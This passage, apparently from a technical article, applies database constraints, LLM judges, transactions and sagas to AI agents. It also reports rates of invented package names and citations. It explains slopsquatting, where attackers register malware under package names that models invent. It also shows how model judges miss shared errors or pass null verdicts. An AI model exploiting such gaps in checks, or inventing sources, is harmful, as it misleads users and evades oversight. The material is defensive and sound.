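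A similar method works for scholarly references. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes a tool that fetches the whole entry from a bibliographic server, so the model doesn't have to recall authors, volume and pages. The shop did the same when it removed the price from the refund schema and looked it up. Searching by title is more likely to find the intended paper than searching by DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, because models citing real papers from memory get the title right most often and the DOI least often.

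### How often models invent packages and references

The best-known figures for invented packages come from Spracklen and colleagues' study of 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the package names that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026, producing 199,840 answers, and checked the names against the live registries that November. The rates of invented names ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the test, was 4.8%.

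The 21.7% figure is therefore out of date for leading open models, though small ones may still do as badly. Commercial models have improved little, since the best one in the older study, GPT-4 Turbo, already had a rate of 3.6%. The models Churilov tested had to answer from memory, so a coding agent that can query the registry should do better.

Searching has made a large difference to the accuracy of scholarly references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in experiments from 2023 to 2025, models invented between 20% and 91% of the references they suggested. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) tested three open-weight models on unsolved research questions, giving them ten biomedical search tools. Of the 4,863 citations they produced, only about 35, or 0.7%, had an identifier that didn't exist. One model, GLM-5.1, did much worse than the others, mostly by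 writing clinical trial numbers from memory. The improvement may not reach every field. Jeong also cites a 2026 audit of mathematical writing in which about 54% of references were fabricated.

Invented references still appear in published work even though models have improved. Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references fail to match any index for ordinary reasons, such as misprints, so the team measured how far the share of unmatched titles exceeded its pre-ChatGPT level. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in the journal archive PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law. They estimate that these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. When bioRxiv preprints with invented references later appeared in journals, 85% of those references were still there.

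An audit in The Lancet found the same trend in biomedicine using a different method that started from each reference's identifier. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises the results: one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Neither audit can prove that a language model wrote any particular reference.

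Many papers at computer science conferences have cited work that does not exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 such papers at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the last one, EMNLP 2025. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) cites a count of 53 accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025. ACL 2026 found more than 100 among its accepted papers during final checks. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

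Audits can also be badly wrong. İlter's *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) first reported, in January, that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced to any work. The corrected version, from November, found 13 invented references out of 9,012, or 0.14%. The first audit had extracted references from PDF files, which garbled many identifiers, and counted the affected references as missing works.

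Nine of the 13 references combined parts of real publications. Two of these gave a real paper's correct arXiv number with an altered title and authors who hadn't written it. A lookup by number alone accepts such a reference, just as the plain foreign key accepts order 1034. Requiring the number, title and authors to match the same record works like the composite key, but is less reliable for references because real papers change titles between versions and indexes spell names differently. İlter's automated author comparison flagged only two of the nine, and at least 54 real references had matching authors but a different title.

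For court filings, there are prominent examples but no comparable rate. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In April 2026, The New York Times reported that a top law firm had admitted to AI errors in a filing. Zhao and colleagues expect invented references to be more common in legal filings than in science, and harder to detect, because the law has weaker systems for checking them. But a case citation names a court, a year and the parties, so a clerk with access to a case-law database can look it up.

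### Real sources that do not support the claim

A reference can pass every existence check and still fail to support the claim it is attached to. One of Jeong's agents wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective and cited a real article by its number, but the article was an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The claim was roughly right, and the agent had named the right trial in its text.

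To measure how often this happens, Jeong had a language model compare each claim with the title and abstract of the cited paper. The model rated 15.9% of the real citations as not supporting the claim at all, and only 37.4% as supporting it fully. A second model from another company rated 10.6% as unsupportive, which is still about fifteen times the rate of invented identifiers. The exact rate is uncertain, since non-experts who checked a small sample found fewer errors and agreed only moderately with the models.

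Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC found a wider gap in long research reports. They gave 14 models 130 research questions, fetched every page the reports cited, and had a model judge whether each page supported the sentence that cited it. For the 11 closed models, at least 94% of links worked, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, and 47.7% of its claims were supported. More searching made support worse. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while their links kept working.

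These scores probably exaggerate the problem. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier uncited sentence in that passage, including any that the model had not meant to source. When uncertain, the judge also counted a claim as unsupported. Neither choice easily explains why support fell so sharply as searching increased, unless longer searches also changed where the models placed citations.

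People make the same mistake. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering some 32,000 references to earlier work. In 16.9% of the references, the source did not quite support the claim it was cited for, including 8.0% where the error was serious. The rate has not improved since the 1980s. Jeong's estimates for models are somewhat above 8.0%, but the studies define errors differently and cover different kinds of text, so we can't tell from them whether people or models make fewer of these errors.

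Exact quotation does not solve this either. A 1980 letter reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that papers have cited the letter more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. Fewer than a fifth of the citations examined in 2017 mentioned that it covered only hospital patients. The letter exists and anyone can quote it exactly, but it doesn't cover patients who take opioids at home. Peer reviewers often miss such errors, and those interviewed for the 2026 paper checked only selected citations. A lookup can't determine whether a source supports a claim, because that depends on what both of them mean.

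### When the table is incomplete or polluted

An incomplete table makes the checker reject real references. Badalova and Mayr ran five checking tools on 104 references, of which 71 were sound and 33 had problems. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound ones. RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged 36 sound references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 problems. Causes of the false alarms included gaps in the databases and errors in reading references from PDFs.

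A checker can limit the damage by returning one of three answers: found, not found or could not check, as İlter's second audit did. Jeong's first count of invented identifiers was more than ten times too high because it treated a refusal from an overloaded server as a missing record. Even a completed search that finds nothing should lead to a closer look, not automatic rejection. İlter sent 326 doubtful references to manual review, and only the 13 mentioned above turned out to be invented.

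A polluted table does more harm, because it makes the checker accept what it should reject. When several papers cite the same invented work, Google Scholar may list it as an entry, and Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. Their own method accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented work cited by enough papers would count as real. That is one more reason to treat their estimate as a minimum.

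With software packages, an attacker can deliberately add bad entries to the table. The attacker asks models for code, collects the package names they invent and registers a malicious package under one of them. Anyone with an email address can register a name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. When a model later suggests that name to a developer, the lookup finds it and the developer installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

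Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. A list of 104 names that all five models invent was accidentally public during that time, but only one was registered, about the same rate as for unpublished names. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect from publishing the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

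*Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the package names that small local models made up already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes of well-known ones. This is consistent with Churilov's rate of 3.6% to 5.0%, which excludes wrong names that someone had already registered. Churilov counts a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model wrote it.

A company can protect itself by checking names against its own list of approved packages, which only its staff can add to. As with the orders table, a name that isn't on the list is not allowed, whatever the public registry contains. But developers must wait for approval when they need a new package, and a model can still choose an approved package that is wrong for the task.

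## Constraints that a second model has to judge

A lookup cannot determine whether a source supports a claim, so developers often use a model judge, a second language model that decides whether the first one's output meets a requirement. Unlike a foreign key check, a judge can be wrong.

### Semantic integrity constraints

Lee, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Integrity Constraints*, propose declaring such requirements in a database's query language. Their subject is databases in which a query can call a language model, for instance to summarise the text in every row. An ordinary constraint blocks a bad change to the stored data, and a semantic integrity constraint blocks a bad output from the model. In the proposed syntax, the shop could process its customers' messages like this:

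```sql
FROM messages
|> EXTEND EXTRACTIVE p'copy the words in {body} that describe the damage' AS damage STRING
|> EXTEND ABSTRACTIVE p'summarise the complaint in {body}' AS summary STRING
|> ASSERT damage GROUNDED
|> ASSERT summary GROUNDED AND LENGTH(summary) < 200
   RETRY 2 IGNORE ON FAIL
```

The quoted text after each letter p is a prompt, which a language model carries out for every message. The ASSERT lines are the constraints. Lee and colleagues sort constraints into six classes, and ordinary code can check some of them:

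| Class | Example from the shop | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The summary has fewer than 200 characters. | Code |
| Inclusion and exclusion | The reply contains the order number; the reply is not rude. | Code for fixed words and patterns, a model for topics and tone |
| Grounding | The copied words appear in the message; the summary agrees with the message. | Code for copied text, a model for a summary |
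| Soundness | The reasoning behind "approve" follows from the message and the shop's policy. | A model |
| Relevance | The summary describes the damage, not the late delivery. | A model |
| Assertion | Any other condition, such as that every link in a reply works. | Depends on the condition |

Most of the constraints that people want are domain constraints, according to earlier research that Lee and colleagues cite, so most need no judge.

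For copied text, software can check grounding with a containment test, which searches the message for the exact text. The mask could also enforce this during generation by letting the model write only passages from the message, but Lee and colleagues knew of no library that did so. A summary uses new words, so a judge or a smaller fact-checking model has to decide whether it agrees with the message.

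Containment does not guarantee that the copied words keep their meaning. If a customer writes "I was afraid it arrived broken, but it works", the passage "it arrived broken" passes the containment check. Both kinds of grounding compare the output only with its source, so an accurate summary of the false complaint about the lamp is also grounded. Conversely, in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), judges told to test agreement with a reference text often flagged correct answers that went beyond it. Asking about correctness instead removed much of this bias for most judges.

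### Retries, failure modes and a later test

RETRY 2 allows the model two more attempts after a failed check. If the output still fails, the failure mode determines what happens. CONTINUE passes the row on and flags it for anyone who later inspects the results. IGNORE leaves out the row and whatever depends on it. ABORT cancels the whole query.

With ABORT, one odd message would stop all the others from being processed, and with CONTINUE, a bad summary could lead to a payment. IGNORE suits the shop if staff then handle the skipped messages. IGNORE would be a poor choice for counting how many lamps arrive broken, because every skipped complaint would lower the count.

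The paper is a design proposal, developed with Rhode Island Hospital, and reports no experiments. In an earlier draft, Lee and colleagues wrote that they were implementing grounding constraints in VectraFlow, a data-processing system at Brown University.

The closest thing to a test is *Evergreen* (2026), a system by two of the same researchers and others. They call it a step towards the earlier vision. It checks a model's statements about a whole table, for example that 776 customers complained about poor driver behaviour. A model answers one narrow question about each row, and ordinary code counts the answers.

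The test used 32 statements, 16 of them unsupported. Used as a plain judge, Claude Opus 4.6 caught about 15 of the unsupported statements but also flagged about 6 supported ones, partly because not every table fitted into its input. Within Evergreen, the same model caught all 16 and wrongly flagged 2, at about five times the cost. Exact counts remained difficult because a few misjudged rows can change a total. The reference answers came from a vote of three strong models, and a researcher who checked 104 of their decisions agreed with 98% of them. The test covers only one kind of grounding constraint and doesn't cover any of the failure modes.

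### What gets past a judge that makes mistakes

Three rates determine how many wrong outputs remain after a check. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong before the check, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the judge catches, and *f* the share of right outputs that it rejects by mistake. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is then

$$\frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d) + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

Suppose the model writes 1,000 summaries, with *e* = 10%, *d* = 80% and *f* = 5%. Then 20 of the 100 wrong summaries pass, along with 855 of the 900 right ones. The shop accepts 875 summaries, of which 20, or 2.3%, are wrong.

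Retries don't lower this share if each new attempt is as likely to be wrong as the last. On a hard message, they can make a wrong summary more likely to pass. Suppose a message is so garbled that every summary of it is wrong, and the judge catches each one with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. Without retries, a wrong summary passes 20% of the time. With up to two retries, one passes 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

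When a model judges the conditions, meeting a narrower one also no longer guarantees meeting a broader one, as databases assume. Any amount that is at most 40 is also at most 50, so a database that enforces the tighter rule doesn't need to check the looser one. *SemReuse* (2026) examined 24 pairs of model-judged conditions in which people judged that one condition implied the other. The implication held exactly only for a pair that repeated the same condition word for word. In the median pair, 9.3% of the rows that met the narrower condition failed the broader one. The shop would therefore have to check both rules.

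### How accurate judges are

The usual test of factual support is LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a given document. Its main score averages the share of supported claims that a judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. In November 2026 the best score was about 79.5%, which Hobbs and Hinson (2026) reached in *GauntletScore* with a product they sell that combines the answers of three models. Do Rosario and Atef (2026) used 495 of the claims in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a much cheaper model that returns only a verdict and a probability.

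The table applies the formula to their results, again assuming that 10% of outputs are wrong before the check. This is realistic, since Hobbs and Hinson cite error rates of 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models from four leading companies when summarising a supplied text.

| Judge | Wrong outputs caught (*d*) | Right outputs rejected (*f*) | Wrong share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example above | 80% | 5% | 2.3% |
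| GauntletScore | 77% | 18% | 3.0% |
| One of its three models alone | 67% | 11% | 4.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 27% | 2.1% |
| Jev | 77% | 18% | 3.1% |

The real judges raise many more false alarms than the hypothetical one. With GPT-6 Astra, about a third of summaries would fail the check, and nearly three quarters of the failed summaries would be correct. Staff who review the failures might soon stop taking them seriously.

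These rates vary widely with the kind of text. GauntletScore caught 93% of the unsupported claims in a set drawn from Wikipedia but 58% of those in news summaries. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, GPT-5 mini missed 0.46% of the wrong answers and rejected 8.5% of the right ones. TruthfulQA has been public for years, so its answers may have been in the model's training data.

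Human labels contain errors too. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), single annotators were correct about 77% of the time on long documents, so some of the mistakes counted against judge models are probably annotator errors.

Code doesn't help either if its rule is a poor test of whether a document supports a claim. GauntletScore includes a rule in ordinary code that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the document. The rule rejected 29 unsupported claims, but it also rejected 107 supported ones.

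The shop therefore has to measure *d* and *f* on its own messages, and Lee and colleagues' design includes a labelling tool for this. Measuring them accurately takes many labels. If staff check 1,000 summaries and find 100 wrong, an estimate of 80% for *d* has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

### Judges that share the writer's mistakes

The value of *d* also depends on which mistakes the writing model makes. If the writing model and the judge misread an ambiguous message the same way, the judge will approve the summary. If such shared misreadings lower *d* from 80% to 50%, then 50 of the 100 wrong summaries pass, and the wrong share of accepted summaries rises from 2.3% to 5.5%. The shop would see only that the judge's rejection rate fell from 12.5% to 9.5%, which looks like an improvement.

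Models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and the errors of more accurate models overlapped more. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, they overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same provider, because any wrong answer the grader shared was marked right.

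Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. To express how much evidence a panel provides, Hossain and colleagues use

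$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar{\rho}}$$

where *n* is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges the correlation was 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten prompt-and-model combinations built from small open models were worth about 3.5. The errors of leading and small models were nearly uncorrelated, but small models make many more of them. A mixed panel of eleven was right on 91.5% of pairs by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges.

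Do Rosario and Atef's counts show the same problem in checking factual support, which is a different task from picking the better response. Of 198 unsupported claims, GPT-6 Astra passed 28 and Jev passed 46. Both passed 24 of the same claims, when independent errors would have led to an overlap of only 6 or 7. Requiring approval from both judges would thus stop only four more unsupported claims than using GPT-6 Astra alone, and would reject 91 of the 297 supported claims instead of 79.

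Unlike GPT-6 Astra, Jev doesn't generate text, but even that difference may not make their errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Jev with ordinary language models at grading against written criteria, and the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

Giving the judge less to decide may help more. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported news summaries, while one of its models alone caught 21, partly because GauntletScore checks a summary sentence by sentence. The shop could also show staff the customer's exact words instead of a summary, so that code can do the check.

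### When the judge gives no verdict

A judge can refuse a request, time out or return something that the software can't read. SQL's treatment of missing values is a warning that software could count a missing verdict as a pass. A CHECK constraint accepts a condition that is null, also called UNKNOWN, so a refund with no amount could pass "amount > 0". A WHERE clause with the same condition would leave that refund out of the search results, because it returns only rows for which the condition is true.

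PostgreSQL once rejected rows for which a check constraint evaluated to null. Baccus and Lane discussed this as a departure from the SQL standard in *check contraints incorrectly reject "null"*, a thread on the PostgreSQL developers' mailing list. PostgreSQL's manual now documents the standard behaviour.

Suppose that the shop stores each summary with the judge's verdict:

```sql
CREATE TABLE summaries (
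    message_no  integer PRIMARY KEY,
    summary     text NOT NULL,
    supported   boolean,
    CHECK (length(summary) < 200 AND supported)
);
```

If the judge times out, the verdict is null. For a short summary, the condition is then "true AND unknown", which is unknown, so the database stores it without the judge's approval. For a summary that is too long, the condition is "false AND unknown", which is false, so the database rejects it. A developer who tests the constraint only with overlong summaries would conclude that it works. Declaring the verdict NOT NULL makes the database reject any summary without a verdict.

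The same mistake is easy to make outside SQL. Software that rejects an output only when the judge returns "unsupported" will accept it when the judge returns a refusal or an empty reply. It should accept an output only when the judge explicitly returns "supported". Hobbs and Hinson scored refused claims as not supported.

That rule keeps unapproved outputs from taking effect, but the system still has to handle them. Lee and colleagues' failure modes cover outputs that fail a check, but not checks that return no verdict. After a timeout, the software should rerun the judge, not the writing model, since nothing suggests that the summary is wrong. If the judge is unsure, the summary should go to a stronger judge or a person, and any payment should wait.

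Abstaining can make a judge's remaining approvals much more reliable. When Jev had to judge every claim, 15.9% of the claims it approved were unsupported. That fell to 2.9% when Do Rosario and Atef counted only its most confident verdicts, which covered just 35% of the claims. Jev also gave 10 wrong verdicts with complete confidence, and no confidence threshold would catch those. GPT-6 Astra's API doesn't provide probabilities, so developers can't set such a threshold for it.

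The shop should accept less doubt when a mistake would do more harm. If a wrong refund costs 40 euros, and a staff member's check costs 2 euros and always finds the error, the shop should skip the check only when the chance of an error is below 5%. If a label only sorts the inbox, the shop can let uncertain cases through with a flag.

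## Transactions: checking a whole task before its effects become real

To refund a customer for the broken lamp, the shop's agent has to record the refund, order the payment, mark the customer's message as settled and write a reply. Even if every step passes its own check, the task can still go wrong, for instance if the software crashes after paying the customer but before recording the refund. Databases handle this by grouping changes into transactions.

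### Four guarantees

Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, defined a transaction by three properties: atomicity (all or nothing), consistency (the change is a correct one) and durability (its effects survive failures). Theo Härder and Andreas Reuter added isolation in 1983, which completed the acronym ACID. The shop's transaction might look like this:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO refunds (refund_no, message_no, order_no, customer_no, amount)
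    VALUES (502, 9001, 1043, 17, 40);
INSERT INTO payments (refund_no, status) VALUES (502, 'waiting');
UPDATE messages SET settled = true WHERE message_no = 9001;
COMMIT;
```

Atomicity means that if the server loses power before the last line runs, the database discards all three changes when it restarts. Durability means that all three survive once the database has confirmed the commit. Isolation determines how much concurrent transactions can affect each other.

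Consistency depends mostly on the shop, because the database enforces only the constraints that someone has declared. A transaction that refunds 50 euros for a 40-euro lamp can be as atomic and durable as one that refunds the correct amount. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for validating AI-generated workflows, makes the same distinction between how admitted work commits, which ACID governs, and whether to admit it, which a separate layer has to decide.

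Some rules can hold only once a task is complete. Suppose every refund must name its payment and every payment must name its refund. Whichever row the software inserts first then breaks a foreign key. According to PostgreSQL's *SET CONSTRAINTS*, a designer can declare such a constraint deferred, so that the database checks it at commit instead of after each statement. This suits an agent, which works out its steps as it goes and may break a rule temporarily before satisfying it. PostgreSQL cannot defer CHECK or NOT NULL constraints, which it checks immediately for each row.

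### Two refunds at once

Suppose that customer 17 reported the broken lamp by email and then again in the shop's chat. The two messages have different numbers, so the rule against paying twice on one message doesn't catch the repeat. Two agents pick them up at the same moment:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads that 30 euros have gone back on order 1043 | |
| 2 | | Reads the same 30 euros |
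| 3 | Finds 30 + 40 ≤ 80 and inserts a refund of 40 | |
| 4 | | Finds 30 + 40 ≤ 80 and inserts a refund of 40 |
| 5 | Commits | |
| 6 | | Commits |

The shop has now refunded 110 euros on an order worth 80, although each agent's total was correct when its software calculated it. Adding up the refunds again just before commit makes this race less likely but doesn't prevent it, because both agents can finish adding before either commits.

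Whether the database prevents this depends on the isolation level. At Read Committed, the default in PostgreSQL, each query reads whatever other transactions had committed when that query began. At Repeatable Read, all queries in a transaction read from one snapshot, taken at its first query. Both levels allow the double refund because the agents insert separate rows, so their writes don't conflict, and neither agent's query returns the other's uncommitted refund.

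Only the strictest level, Serializable, stops it. PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* explains that transactions at this level must have the same effect as if they had run one at a time in some order. No order would produce this result, because whichever agent went second would have read 70 euros instead of 30. PostgreSQL therefore cancels one of the transactions with an error. The shop's software has to rerun that transaction from the beginning, and this time the total would be 70 + 40, which exceeds 80.

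*TOKI* (2026), a study of shared memory for agents, tested three transaction isolation levels on PostgreSQL 17.10. When two transactions read the same data and then changed different rows, both committed in all 30 runs at Read Committed and at Repeatable Read, and never at Serializable. The tests forced the transactions to overlap, so the results show which errors each level permits but not how often they would occur in production.

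Another remedy is for the software to lock the row for order 1043 with SELECT FOR UPDATE before adding up the refunds. The second agent's transaction then waits until the first has committed, and reads 70. This works at Read Committed but can fail at the supposedly safer Repeatable Read level, where the second transaction takes its snapshot before it gets the lock and so still reads 30 after waiting.

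The third remedy is to store a running total with each order, which turns a rule about many rows into a rule about one:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders
    ADD refunded numeric NOT NULL DEFAULT 0,
    ADD CHECK (refunded <= total);

-- after filling in the new column from past refunds, for each new one:
UPDATE orders SET refunded = refunded + 40 WHERE order_no = 1043;
```

When both agents run the update, the second update waits for the first, then adds 40 to the new total of 70, and the CHECK rejects the result, 110. The database has to do the addition. If each agent's software read 30, added 40 and wrote back 70, both writes would pass the check and one refund would be missing from the total. A trigger on the refunds table can run the update whenever anyone inserts a refund, so no one has to remember to run it.

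| Method | What happens to the second refund | What every writer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Read Committed or Repeatable Read alone | It goes through. | |
| Serializable | The database cancels one transaction, and the retry finds 70. | Use Serializable |
| Lock on the order, at Read Committed | It waits, then finds 70. | Take the lock first |
| Running total with CHECK and trigger | The database rejects it. | Nothing |

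The last column is the reason to put a rule in the database. A rule in the agent's code doesn't bind the staff's refund screen, a developer who corrects a record by hand or the agent that the shop buys next year. PostgreSQL's *Data Consistency Checks at the Application Level* says that business rules are very difficult to enforce with Read Committed transactions, because the data can change between one statement and the next. It suggests making Serializable the default and adding triggers that check that no transaction uses a weaker isolation level. Minimal Modeling's *Database Constraints, pt. I* describes how two programs can each look for the value 3, find nothing and insert it. It explains that the database's own unique constraint prevents this by letting only one process at a time check and insert.

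### The time a model takes to think

These remedies work only if the read and the write happen in one transaction. An agent usually looks up the refunds in one tool call, generates text, and then writes the new record in another call. If each call is its own transaction, Serializable isolation cannot detect that the write depends on the read, because the read's transaction ended before the write's began.

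Keeping one transaction open for the whole task would connect them. But agents may run for hours or even days, as *CoAgent* (2026) notes, and anyone else who needs the same rows would have to wait or have their work cancelled. Deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for the other, would also become more common. Garcia-Molina and Salem's *Sagas* (1987) cites an analysis in which their frequency grows with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so a transaction that touches twice as many objects would deadlock sixteen times as often.

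Giving each agent its own copy of the data and merging the copies later avoids the waiting. *CoAgent* points out that this provides only weak isolation, similar to Read Committed. Both copies would show 30 euros refunded, and the merged data would include both new refunds of 40 euros. It is better for the shop to let the agent work outside any transaction, then use one short transaction, with one of the protections above, to repeat the checks against the current data and write the result.

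That leaves out agents that write nothing. Suppose one agent reads that 50 euros remain on an order and tells a second agent, which issues the refund. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026) tested such arrangements in 900 sessions with GPT-4o. Its version of snapshot isolation, the technique behind PostgreSQL's Repeatable Read, rechecked what an agent had read only if that agent also wrote something. In 3% of the sessions with a triage agent that only read, the agent's decision reached others without a recheck. Locking the data before the agent reads it closes this gap. It also avoids model calls whose results the software would later discard, but other agents have to wait or drop the task.

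### Holding back what cannot be undone

A database can discard a row that it has not committed, but it cannot recall an email. For agents, the software between the model and its tools therefore has to delay some effects until the whole task has passed its checks. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort effects by whether the software can delay them and whether it can undo them:

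| Effect | Example | During the task | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A hotel booking with free or paid cancellation | Happens at once | The software cancels it |
| Bufferable | A change to a local file | Waits | The software discards it |
| Irreversible | An email or a bank transfer | Waits in a queue | The software discards it |

In the Atomix example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. Atomix sends the bookings immediately because the agent needs the real confirmations to continue. It queues the email and notifies the agent that the email is waiting. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the bookings in reverse order and deletes the email.

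A queue works only when the rest of the task doesn't depend on a reply. If the shop's agent has to ask the supplier whether a replacement lamp is in stock, it can't finish the task until that email has been sent. The shop would have to treat the question and the refund as two separate transactions.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on customer service tasks for a shop, making tool calls fail 30% of the time. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving stray effects, and six other methods completed between 0% and 7%. A seventh, which restores a saved checkpoint and replays the work, did about as well at 53%, but restoring an agent's memory can't undo a sent email. In a separate test, Atomix held back all 500 emails that should not go out and released all 500 that should. These results depend on a developer marking the email tool as irreversible. Atomix doesn't itself evaluate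 an email's content, but a developer can add a check for that just before commit, using a rule, a model judge or a required proof for each action.

Releasing the queue is difficult because the shop's database and the bank can't commit together. The transaction above records the payment in the database as "waiting", and a separate program sends it afterwards. If that program crashes just after sending, it can't determine on restart whether the payment was sent. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique number sent with each payment so that the bank can recognise and ignore a repeat. One queued action may still succeed and the next fail permanently. Atomix reports such cases to a person, because software that sits above two independent services can't guarantee that both succeed or both fail.

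### Compensation

Some effects have to happen before the task is complete, and some turn out to be wrong only later. Garcia-Molina and Salem's answer to long transactions covers the first kind. They split a long transaction into steps $T_1, \ldots, T_n$, each a short transaction of its own, and give each step $T_i$ a compensating transaction $C_i$. They call the result a saga. The system guarantees that one of two sequences runs:

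$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_1 \quad (0 \le j < n)$$

Either every step succeeds, or the system compensates for the completed ones in reverse order.

A compensating transaction reverses the effect of an earlier step without restoring the old data. Suppose the agent reserves a replacement lamp, lowering the stock from 12 to 11, and another customer then buys one, leaving 10. To cancel the reservation, the software has to add one to the current stock, making it 11. Restoring the old figure of 12 would count a lamp that has already been sold.

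Sagas give up isolation to gain speed. Between steps, other transactions can read partial results and act on them. If the agent had reserved the last lamp, a customer might have found it sold out and bought one elsewhere, and cancelling the reservation would not recover the lost sale.

The 1990 paper *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* deals with the second kind, a transaction that passed the system's checks but that people later find to be a mistake. The false complaint about the lamp is an example. If the shop learns that the lamp works, it can try to recover the 40 euros from the customer's card, but the card may have expired. Jim Gray made a similar point in The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), saying that the system compensates as best it can and that sometimes a human has to step in.

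Designers of agent systems must also decide whether the software or the model works out the compensation. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's design, each step registers its compensating program, along with the values it needs, when the step ends. The system must store that program reliably, since it may have to run after a crash. SagaLLM, a 2025 system that applies sagas to groups of agents, leaves more to the model. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM prompts a language model to find the inputs for the compensating calls, which the model can get wrong. For instance, it might cancel the reservation on order 1034 instead of order 1043. If the software stores "cancel the reservation on order 1043" when it makes the reservation, the model doesn't have to find the order number.

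Undoing completed steps is harder when the task passes to another company's agent, which has never seen the plan. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) proposes attaching the compensating action to the token that authorises the other agent to act, because only the token passes between the companies. Its example involves a letting agency and a deposit that no compensating action can return. An agent should therefore leave steps that can't be undone until everything else has succeeded, where the order of the task allows.

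### Violations spread over several steps

Delaying effects lets a checker examine a whole task before anything becomes final. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around that check. In its main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an API key, which works like a password for software. The agent summarises the logs, writes a note and prepares a message to the team's chat. Reading logs, summarising them and posting to colleagues are all routine, but together they can carry the key from the logs to a channel that isn't authorised to receive it.

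Chen and colleagues give the argument in general form. Let *H* be the full history of a task, and let π(*H*) be the part of it that a given check receives. Suppose that *H* breaks a rule, *H′* does not, and

$$\pi(H) = \pi(H')$$

If a check receives only the text of the chat message, it can't distinguish a summary of public information from one based on the secret logs. It has to return the same verdict for both, so it either lets the violation through or blocks legitimate work. The theorem concerns what information a check has, so it also applies to whole-task checks whenever the record of the task is incomplete.

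Cordon runs each task in three phases:

1. **Prepare.** The agent works as usual, but its file changes go to a copy and its outgoing messages and requests go to a queue. Cordon records which results each later step used.
2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the whole record against the user's request, the permissions that the agent holds and the system's rules. One rule forbids any path from secret material to an unauthorised destination. Another forbids untrusted input from justifying changes to sensitive files.
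3. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon applies the changes and releases the approved messages. Otherwise it discards both and keeps a record for audit.

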